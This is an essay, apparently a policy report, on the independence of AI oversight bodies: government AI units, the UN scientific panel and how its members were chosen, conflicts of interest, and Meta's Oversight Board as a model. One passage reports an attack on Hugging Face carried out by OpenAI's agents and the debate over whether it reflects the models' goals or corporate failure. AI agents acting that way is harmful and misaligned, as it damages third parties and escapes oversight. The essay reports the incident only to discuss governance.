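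The Super Intelligence Force has the least independence. Trump created it on October 4, 2026, to keep America in the lead in "super intelligence", his term for AI, and to protect the interests of all Americans. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's post, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

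Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the federal government should play, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due around February 1, 2027. He also said that "the risk of not being first is high". A month earlier, he told CNBC that a pause in development was not a good strategy, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The report is best read as the administration's own view, though he may be right about a pause.

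*Slaughter* also weakened the job protection of Ferguson, who sits on the force. Before the ruling, an FTC chairman who defied the president could lose the chairmanship but had a legal right to stay on as a commissioner. Now the president can remove him from the FTC altogether.

### Scoring formal independence

Fabrizio Gilardi, a political scientist, adapted a measure for central banks to build the best-known index of formal independence, in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002). Its items fall into five groups covering the agency's head, its board, its relations with the government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each item gets a score from 0 (no independence) to 1, and the index is the average of the five group averages.

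The table below uses only four items and a simple average. It is an illustration and not a full Gilardi score, and the FTC is there for comparison:

| Item | CAISI | EU AI Office | FTC before *Slaughter* | FTC after *Slaughter* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Head's term of office | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Who appoints the head | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Rules on dismissal | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
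| Source of the budget | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.33 | 0.25 | 2.72 | 2.05 |
| Average (total ÷ 4) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

CAISI and the AI Office score 0 for term because neither head has a fixed term. The AI Office gets 0.25 for appointment because the commissioners appoint its head collectively, while a single department chooses CAISI's. CAISI gets 0.33 for dismissal, the index's score when no specific rule exists. The AI Office gets 0 for dismissal because EU staff rules let the Commission retire a senior official "in the interests of the service", which is close to full discretion. The FTC gets 0.50 for its budget because fees on company mergers pay for part of its work.

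CAISI's slightly higher score means very little, since the lack of a rule did not protect Burns. Averaging also understates how much independence the FTC lost. Its score fell by only a quarter, but a seven-year term gives much less protection if the president can end it at any time. The budget item has a different flaw. It gives full marks to an agency funded entirely by fees from the industry it regulates. Gilardi designed the index to measure independence from politicians, so a body with a high score could still be captured by industry.

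### Whether legal protection works in practice

In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tested whether formal independence makes regulators independent in practice. They compared regulators across countries and used how often agency heads were replaced as a sign of political control, since a government that controls an agency can replace its head at will. Agencies with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice.

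Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence because an obedient agency head may stay for years. The countries that write strong protections may be those whose politicians would respect an agency's independence anyway. Martino Maggetti (2007), who compared a smaller set of western European regulators, concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

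American experience supports both findings. The SEC's statute never gave its commissioners for-cause protection, but presidents generally treated them as if they had it, as Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in *Slaughter*. The law matters most once such a custom ends, and Trump's dismissals show how quickly that can happen.

Governments can also respond to legal protection by appointing loyalists. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied about 700 senior appointments at regulators in 16 western European countries and found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job at agencies with greater formal independence. A minister who cannot dismiss the head later has more reason to choose a loyalist at the start. William Humphrey was this kind of appointee. Gorsuch describes him as a loyal Republican with close connections to timber companies that the FTC had investigated.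 Protection from dismissal therefore needs to come with a fair appointment process, or it may keep a loyalist in office.

### The democratic objection

Roberts made the democratic case against independent agencies in *Slaughter*. If a president controls the whole executive branch, voters know whom to blame for its mistakes and can vote that person out. He added that agencies insulated from the president often become more dependent on Congress, so they do not escape politics. Philosophical objections to rule by experts go further, but this narrower one also has force. An AI commission that delayed a useful medical model for a year could cause deaths, and the patients would have no vote on its members.

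The objection assumes that voters can see what the government did. They usually can with a tax rise, but an official who suppresses a confidential safety test may never face blame, because voters don't know the test took place. Giving the agency some independence, especially over what it publishes, could therefore make elected leaders more accountable.

A common compromise is to let elected politicians set the goals and leave individual decisions to the agency. Since 1997 the British government has set the inflation target, and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rate to meet it. In AI, a legislature could ban the release of any model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, and the agency would judge whether a particular model does so.

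The division is less clear in AI, because "substantial help" has no agreed measure as inflation does. Whoever decides what the phrase means is making policy, and a strict reading could keep useful biology tools off the market. The agency should therefore publish its interpretation and its reasons, and the legislature should review them regularly.

Elected leaders may also need to overrule the agency in an emergency. The British Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but it must put them before Parliament. A similar rule for AI would let a minister approve a model that the agency had rejected, through a signed order that gave reasons and expired after a few months. In the United States, the president can now get much the same result by dismissing commissioners. Congress could require him to publish his reasons for each dismissal, although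 no court has decided whether Congress may do so.

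## Choosing the members of an expert panel

Legal protection can stop a government from dismissing its experts, but it does little to help if the experts all make the same mistake. The members of a panel may each have no declared conflicts of interest and still have trained in the same few laboratories, taken grants from the same foundation, or settled on the same view of AI years ago. Checking members one at a time will not reveal what they have in common.

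### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Averaging many people's estimates usually improves accuracy because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel out, but any errors they share remain. In 1985, the decision analysts Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler showed how sharply shared errors limit the value of a large group.

Suppose n members each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of people a dangerous model could harm. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one member's error tells you nothing about another's, while 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of the panel's average estimate is:

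σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 40 members and a correlation of 0.3, the bottom of the fraction is 1 + 39 × 0.3, or 12.7, and 40 divided by 12.7 is about 3. The panel's average is only about as accurate as the average of three independent experts. Other sizes and correlations give:

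| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 80 | 9.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

Adding members to a panel soon stops helping much if their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between two members' errors is r, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent members, which is 3.3 when r is 0.3. Ten members with a correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 5.3 independent members, so they do better than 80 members with a correlation of 0.3.

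The 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody can measure the correlation for an AI panel without knowing the right answers, because members who agree may all be right. The formula also assumes that members are equally accurate and that the panel takes a plain average of their estimates. Real panels argue until they can agree on a text. The argument may correct a mistake that one member has noticed, or it may spread the opinion of the most famous member. The formula also leaves out any constant bias. If every member tends to underestimate a risk by half, the average will too, even if their other errors are unrelated.

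The formula is still useful for comparing ways of choosing members. Suppose 20 of the 40 members belong to one school of thought, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.5, while every other pair has a correlation of 0.1. The effective number is about 4.6. If only five members belonged to that school, it would be about 7.8. Limiting the size of the largest group therefore raises the effective number much more than adding members does.

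### Expertise, balance of interests and representation

Choosing the most knowledgeable people gives a panel more accurate members, which suits narrow technical questions such as whether a test could have missed a dangerous ability. But the leading AI experts come from a small number of universities and companies, so they tend to have similar training and ties to the industry. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2021 that more than half of the AI faculty they examined at four leading universities had received money from large technology companies.

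A panel can instead balance interests, on the theory that members with opposing stakes will check each other's bias. The US Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. Balancing works best when the interests conflict, as those of employers and trade unions often do. AI developers compete for customers but may all want the same weak rule. Members who represent an interest are also not independent, and US law doesn't treat them as if they were. It exempts them from the criminal conflict-of-interest rule that applies to members who serve as individual experts.

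In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security set up a board to advise on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose its 22 members. They included civil rights leaders, academics and public officials, but 13 ran large companies, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. These executives knew how their systems worked and could carry out whatever they recommended. They also held a majority on a board whose advice could lead to rules for their own companies. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework developed with the board. A more independent board might also have recommended a voluntary framework, since the department had little power to impose duties on developers. The Trump administration dismissed the members of the department's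 advisory committees in January 2025.

The UN has since done something similar. Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* reports that the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, convened a commission in July 2026. Its members include Huang and Amazon's chief executive, as well as an Anthropic co-founder, heads of state and policymakers. Such a body can be a good place to negotiate, as long as nobody mistakes its statements for an independent assessment.

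A panel would avoid much of this problem by drawing on industry's knowledge but keeping its own judgement separate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN's expert committee hear from developers through an industry advisory council and from civil society through a second council. It would also allow up to three people with ties to industry in each working group.

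Choosing for representation means looking for members from different countries, professions or sections of the public. Citizens' assemblies go furthest, choosing their members by lot. Representation can make members less likely to share the same errors, because someone who has watched a model fail in Yoruba knows about a problem that researchers in California may not. It also gives more people a reason to accept the result. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) points out that questions such as how a state should attract AI investment are political, so technical expertise alone cannot answer them. However, members who owe their seats to a government might defend its position, and members from 40 countries may still hold similar opinions if they studied in the same ten departments.

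### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN chooses members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for both expertise and representation. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates for their expertise, also considering geography, gender and nominations from governments, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve.

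More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The 19 women and 21 men he recommended come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. Their terms run from February 12, 2026, to February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

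Desmarais (2026) reported for Euronews that the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine had raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. But the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. According to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Mexico's representative regretted that anyone had requested a vote "on the list as a whole".

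A single vote on the whole panel makes it hard for one government to block a scientist it dislikes, but it also forces a government with a sound objection to one candidate to accept or reject everybody. A small ethics committee would deal with such objections without giving governments a veto if it reviewed each candidate before the vote and published its reasons for clearing anyone a government challenged.

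The limit of two members per affiliation helps prevent one employer from dominating, but the UN has no similar limit on members who share a funder, former employer or school of thought. Company employees may serve. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* identifies Joëlle Barral as a research leader at Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse as a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. Citizen Portal's unofficial summary of a UN briefing says that the members are unpaid. If so, the panel saves money and avoids one source of influence, but it may favour people whose employers can afford to give them the time.

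Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. A negotiating draft from June 2025 (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged disclosure, but it covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The next draft (United Nations, 2025) required disclosure and dropped those three adjectives. The final duty is stronger overall because it is compulsory, and it still covers potential conflicts because it applies to interests that "may affect" impartiality. It is less clear whether members must report ties that look bad but that they consider harmless, which matters because members are poor judges of their own bias.

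### Donors, states and the secretariat

The United Nations' AI panel relies on voluntary contributions. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a charitable funder created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam. The General Assembly's resolution also invites the private sector to contribute, so an AI developer could legally donate.

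A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the list of donors gave no amounts or conditions, and that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interest, but added that this was "not evidence of capture". They disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

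They also asked whether governments can alter the panel's findings, as they can the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line. The UN says it does not review or approve the AI panel's findings, and the resolution lets the panel write briefs on topics it chooses. States keep a less direct power, because the General Assembly may decide at a review in 2027, well before the members' terms end, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to anger too many governments before then.

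Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need scientific assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence for their assessments to be credible. Separating the panel's staff from the UN's policy work would help protect that freedom. The UN digital office, which runs the panel's secretariat, has its own policy goals, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the secretariat and the office's policy work. A partial firewall already exists, because the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration.

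Publishing each member's declaration would be the most useful reform. The IPCC's experience shows why an internal review is not enough. In March 2026 its conflict-of-interest committee reported no conflicts among the experts writing its next assessment. The *Guardian* then examined 223 lead authors in one working group and identified 20 cases of strong concern, according to National Herald's *IPCC authors linked to Saudi Aramco, fossil fuel interests*. One author worked for the oil company Saudi Aramco, but the IPCC listed him under Imperial College London, where he held an honorary post. Outsiders can catch such an omission only if they know what the author declared. The European Medicines Agency already puts its experts' declaration forms in a searchable database, as Tucker and colleagues note.

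### Whether the panel has a shared outlook

Tucker and colleagues also thought the report gave too much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They wrote that this emphasis mirrors the research of some of the panel's most prominent members. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, is one of the best-known scientists to warn of catastrophic risks.

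The report covers a wide range of subjects, including child safety, languages that AI serves badly and the concentration of power in a few companies. Its emphasis on catastrophe may reflect the evidence rather than the members' backgrounds, but readers cannot tell because the panel did not explain how it ranked its topics. The panel presented a "broad consensus" and said no member was expected to endorse every point, without recording who disagreed about what. The members had about three months to write the report, which left little time to set out their differences.

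The panel could find out how much its members disagree by asking each of them to estimate important quantities privately before they meet, then publishing the range of answers without names. This would also preserve some of the independence that discussion tends to destroy. Governments would know from a wide range that the consensus was fragile, though a narrow one would not prove that the members were right.

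Members who have nothing else in common can still make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. The report warns that developers conduct many safety assessments themselves. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel's own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. If a benchmark overstates what models can do, 40 members who trust it will all overestimate the models, whatever their nationality.

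Definitions can carry a shared assumption too. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it, and so makes it harder to see who is responsible for harm. The panel's report does identify design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm in one area, as Salvaggio acknowledges, so the omission did not stop the panel from recognising human responsibility there.

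The argument resumed when the panel devoted its first thematic brief to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treated a company's failure of security and oversight mainly as a problem with the model's goals. The choice of incident is easy to defend because few AI accidents have been as large or as well documented. The framing is more debatable, although the brief does mention liability and "deliberate corporate choices". The critics have their own assumptions, including the contested view that the agents' written reasoning is only plausible text and not evidence of their intentions. A panel that included both sides and published their disagreement would be more informative than one that left either out.

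### The Byline Times investigation

In September 2026 the British newspaper *Byline Times* accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to its headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

Some ties of this kind are easy to confirm. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. He founded this non-profit to develop safer AI, and its first funders in 2025 included Open Philanthropy and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still purely a non-profit. Omidyar Network, now one of the panel's donors, invested in Ressa's news company,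 Rappler, in 2015 and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018.

None of these facts shows that a donor influenced a finding. To infer influence, one would need to know what the donor wanted, and even that is unclear. An investor in Anthropic might prefer a report that played down the dangers of AI and so discouraged strict rules. But Tucker, Dignum and Ericson think dramatic accounts of misbehaving models help developers by advertising how powerful their products are. If critics can read either a reassuring or an alarming report as serving the same investor, a report's conclusions are poor evidence of that investor's influence.

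The same caution applies to members with jobs in industry. In The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, Barral says "investing in fear is not that helpful", an opinion that suits her employer, Google DeepMind. Ressa, who does not work for an AI developer, also criticised this rhetoric at the event. Barral's job is a current and serious conflict of interest under the criteria used for individual members, but her remark doesn't show that the job influenced her opinion.

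If the UN acknowledged that panel members had conflicts of interest, it would not be admitting that they were biased. But readers would still not know which members had conflicts or what the UN did about them. The UN could tell them by publishing the declarations of interest it already collects, dating each entry and listing any discussions that a member stayed out of.

### Two other ways to choose experts

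The EU has stricter rules than the UN for its scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. Article 68 of the AI Act requires members to have current expertise and to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This excludes employees of Google DeepMind or Microsoft, who could sit on the UN's panel. Every expert must also publicly declare their interests. In 2025, the Commission sought 60 experts for renewable two-year terms.

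The exclusion deprives the EU of some of the people who know the latest models best, though the panel could still question them as witnesses. The rule is aimed at AI providers, so it does not clearly cover an academic whose research depends on a foundation with shares in a provider. It also does little about experts who share an outlook. The European Commission chooses the members and its AI Office manages their conflicts of interest, so the panel is more independent of companies than of the Commission.

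Britain commissioned Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had representatives on the expert panel that oversaw the first full edition, the UK government said when it published the report in January 2025. Bengio led the writers, who had full discretion over the content. Governments therefore chose most of the overseers, but Britain's choice of chair probably did more to determine who wrote the report and how.

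Some of the people who supported and reviewed the work had institutional ties in common. The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) lists a secretariat hosted by Britain's AI Safety Institute, with one member from Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The AI Safety Institute also commented on the draft, as did the Centre for the Governance of AI. The outside reviewers of the 2025 edition included AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Reviewers can catch errors without controlling a text, but readers should know which comments the writers accepted.

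Bengio now leads both this report and the UN's panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as two separate confirmations. This applies even though he may well be the best person for each job and other members can outvote him. If the two reports' errors had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent reports under the formula.

### Philanthropic money and AI safety expertise

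Critics argue more broadly that a few wealthy donors have decided who counts as an AI safety expert. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has given several hundred million dollars to work on AI risk. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute. A young researcher could therefore win a fellowship, a grant and a government post that all depended on money from Dustin Moskovitz, who funds Open Philanthropy and was an early investor in Anthropic.

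Funders have also tried to shape the institutions themselves. Anamitra Deb, a managing director at Omidyar Network, co-wrote *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, whose title argues for donor-led institution building. This is legitimate advocacy, but it means the network does more than give money to the UN's panel.

Defenders reply that hardly anyone else would pay for the research. For most of the 2010s, governments spent little on preventing advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and companies had less reason to fund research that might slow them down. Even when the US National Science Foundation started a $20 million programme on safe AI systems in 2023, Open Philanthropy helped fund it. Refusing the money would have left the field smaller and more dependent on developers.

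This is a good reason not to blame researchers for taking grants, but it doesn't make their judgements independent of one another. A funder can support people who already agree with it, without telling anyone what to think. The reply is also weaker than it was, because Britain committed £100 million to its frontier AI taskforce in 2023 and governments now run their own testing institutes.

Excluding everyone with a philanthropic grant would remove much of the field's expertise and leave more seats for people with industry funding. A better rule would limit how many members depend on any one funder. Before choosing a panel, the appointing authority could ask every candidate to name their three largest sources of income and research money over the previous five years, including money received through an intermediary such as a fellowship programme. If no more than five of 40 members could share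 a main funder, a donor could still support excellent researchers but could not be the main funder of half the panel.

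## Giving the body power, making it answer for its decisions, and checking its record

A well-chosen panel achieves little if the company it advises can ignore or abolish it. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that AI companies' internal teams for protecting the public good will be largely ineffective unless they are independent. Google and the police equipment maker Axon went further by recruiting outsiders, but gave them no power to stop anything.

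### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight members were to discuss difficult uses of AI, such as facial recognition, at four meetings that year. They could give advice and publish a summary of their discussions, but they could not stop a product.

More than 2,000 Google employees soon signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The dispute was about who sat on the council, so the case is poor evidence of whether Google would have followed its advice. But it shows how easily a company can end a body that has no charter, fixed terms or money of its own.

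Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 to advise it on new products. The board could publish its views but not veto a product. In 2019 it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed to hold off.

In the spring of 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Board members had urged the company not to announce it. Nine of them resigned, and Axon paused the project as they left.

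The resignations probably influenced Axon more than the vote did, though the public reaction to the plan was also hostile. But members can resign only once. After they leave, the company has fewer critics to answer, and if it was following their advice voluntarily, it can change its mind. Axon's earlier restraint on facial recognition did not last. In December 2025, AP reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with the technology.

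Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* found only limited research on how companies should set up such boards, so designers have to learn mostly from individual cases. Meta's Oversight Board is the most useful case because it has lasted longest and has some real power.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Mark Zuckerberg first suggested a kind of supreme court for his company in April 2018, shortly before members of Congress questioned him about its conduct. The first members of the Oversight Board joined in 2020. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (Douek, 2024) describes a design for 40 members, each serving up to three three-year terms. The Board has never come close to that size, and it had 20 members in July 2026, according to the Oversight Board (2026).

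Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose the other original members. Now the Board's own members choose candidates, and the trustees who hold its money formally appoint them. Meta says that it cannot fire members and that its employees, their spouses, former employees and majority stakeholders may not serve. Hardly anyone could own most of Meta, so the rule against majority stakeholders excludes almost nobody. An AI company that copies these rules should bar members from owning any of its shares.

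The Board's power over Meta depends on what kind of opinion it issues:

| Opinion | Who starts it | What Meta must do |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on a post | A user who appeals, or Meta | Restore or remove the post, along with identical posts in a similar context |
| Recommendation attached to a decision | The Board | Reply in public within 60 days |
| Advisory opinion on a policy | Meta | Reply in public |

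The charter calls the Board's decisions on posts binding but does not say who would enforce them. Douek also points out that the Board had no say over advertising, groups, the features of Meta's platforms or how they amplify some posts over others. At first it could not even review a decision to leave a post up. Its remit has grown since then. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that by June 2026 the Board was criticising Meta's rules on account bans.

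Douek compares the arrangement to the courts of authoritarian governments, which may let judges decide ordinary cases freely but keep them away from anything that matters to the regime. She describes Meta's design as "fairly robust independence mechanisms within an extremely limited jurisdiction". The comparison is harsh, but Meta's conduct supports it. In January 2025, Zuckerberg ended the company's US fact-checking programme and loosened its hate speech rules without consulting the Board, whose co-chair called the changes a surprise.

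According to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*, a coalition of more than 250 groups then urged the members to resign together. The members stayed, and in April 2025 they rebuked Meta for acting "hastily". Resigning made more sense for Axon's advisers, who had no power to lose. If the Oversight Board's members had resigned, they would have given up their power to make binding decisions on posts without reversing the new policy.

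### How secure the Board's funding is

Meta pays the Board through an irrevocable trust, so it cannot take back money it has already put in. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* reports that Meta committed $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in 2022, and later pledged at least $35 million a year through 2027. CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028* gives the minimum as $30 million a year.

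The trust does not require Meta to keep paying after that. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and told members it might end the funding after 2028. Staff were expecting more layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board.

In May Meta added the $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028. This is less than half of one year's funding under the earlier pledge, though the trust may have other funds left. Co-chair Paolo Carozza announced the payment without giving the amount, and in the same statement praised Meta's leadership in supporting independent scrutiny (Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding*). An overseer that has to ask for more money every few years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though his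 praise may have been just courtesy.

Meta can also keep the Board from finding other funders. Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reports that the Board asked in autumn 2025 to change its legal documents so it could work for AI companies. Meta must consent to the changes and had not done so by the following April. Meta has a legitimate concern, because members have learned confidential details of its systems and would be advising its competitors. Still, a company that can stop paying an overseer and block its other income has much control over whether the overseer survives.

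An endowment would be safer than repeated payments. If a body needed $30 million a year and could spend 4 percent of its capital each year, it would need $750 million at the start. That is less than 1 percent of the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in its share offering.

### The Board's compliance record

The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* that Meta has kept its promise to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts. They have an obvious interest in the Board's success, but they also list changes that outsiders can check. Meta now tells users which rule they broke when it removes a post, and it has a protocol for wars, contested elections and other crises. Douek agrees that the Board won meaningful reforms, including some that activists had sought for years.

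These successes cover a very small part of Meta's decisions. Social Media Today reports that the Board received almost 400,000 appeals in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, which is about one for every 7,500 appeals. The Board chooses cases that could affect many other posts, so this ratio understates its influence. Its decisions are also expensive. Engadget reports that the Board has received more than $280 million from Meta and published more than 200 decisions, which comes to roughly $1.4 million each, although the money also paid for its policy work.

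In Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, Carozza said it had "always been a little bit of a fiction" that single decisions mean much in themselves. He thinks they are useful mainly for drawing attention to wider problems. On those problems the Board can only recommend changes, and as evidence of its success it cites the 75 percent of its recommendations that Meta has adopted at least in part.

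That figure gives every recommendation the same weight. If Meta reworded 15 notices to users and rejected five changes that would have cost it advertising revenue, it would score 75 percent. In May 2026 Meta declined to write separate rules for AI-generated content, and said it was already doing something else the Board had asked for. The Board had wanted the separate rules to tie its other proposals together (Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*). Douek mainly objects that the Board tracks whether Meta adopts its recommendations and not whether the changes make users better off.

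She also argues that the Board avoids the hardest questions, the ones Meta created it to answer. CJR's *Did the Facebook Oversight Board drop the ball on Trump?* (2021) recounts the Board's 2021 ruling on Facebook's indefinite suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol. The Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook had no rule allowing an indefinite one, and it gave the company six months to choose a penalty itself. That may have been sound legal reasoning, since the company should follow its own rules, but it returned the most controversial decision to the people who had asked for help with it.

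### What Board members advise AI companies

Several members of the Oversight Board recommended a similar arrangement for AI in 2026. In July, Yoshino and Lemos set out the minimum conditions, including irrevocable funding, members from around the world with fixed and staggered terms, and removal only for cause. The body should publish reasoned decisions and state which ones bind the company. The company should have to respond publicly to all of them. The body should also judge the company against standards that the company cannot change for its own convenience, such as international human rights law.

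In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, their colleague Suzanne Nossel had already criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models, calling it a document about "vibes, not rights" and arguing for outside oversight. Her *Tying Tech to the Mast* (2026), published in September, draws on her experience at the Board to assess what oversight of frontier AI would require. The title refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to a temptation he foresaw. On October 1 the Board itself addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

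The Board needs new sources of money and would like AI companies to provide some of it, so its members have an interest in the oversight model they recommend. Nossel denied that she was pitching the Board to Anthropic. Some AI companies have privately said they would be open to working with the Board, but none has said so publicly. In July the Board published a study of whether ten AI models restrict their users' free expression. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* described the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

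Most of their advice is sensible despite this interest, and the Board's own history supports much of it. But that history shows that irrevocable funding is not enough when the founder decides whether to renew it. The advice also needs adapting, because mistakes and delays that are tolerable in content moderation may not be in AI oversight. Meta can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra's cyber rating only two days before it began releasing the model, while the Board can take months over a case. A board that oversees releases therefore needs the power to delay them until it has decided.

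In March 2026, Just Security published a broader proposal for independent boards that work alongside civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and user councils. With several bodies, a company can't as easily silence all its critics by cutting one budget. But each body can also blame the others for a missed danger, so one of them should be clearly responsible for the decision to release a model.

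### Making the body answer without controlling it

A body that can block releases can misuse that power, so someone has to be able to question its decisions. But a developer or minister who could reverse those decisions at will would control the body. The best way to avoid this is to let outsiders examine how the body reached a decision without letting them dictate the result.

They can do so only if the body publishes its reasons, including the evidence it considered, the standard it applied and why the model did or didn't meet it. It can put dangerous details in a confidential annex. Douek complains that the Oversight Board's decisions, though long, cite international human rights law without explaining what view of free speech guides them, which makes the next decision hard to predict. A developer should be able to read an AI body's reasons and make a good guess at how it would treat a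 similar model.

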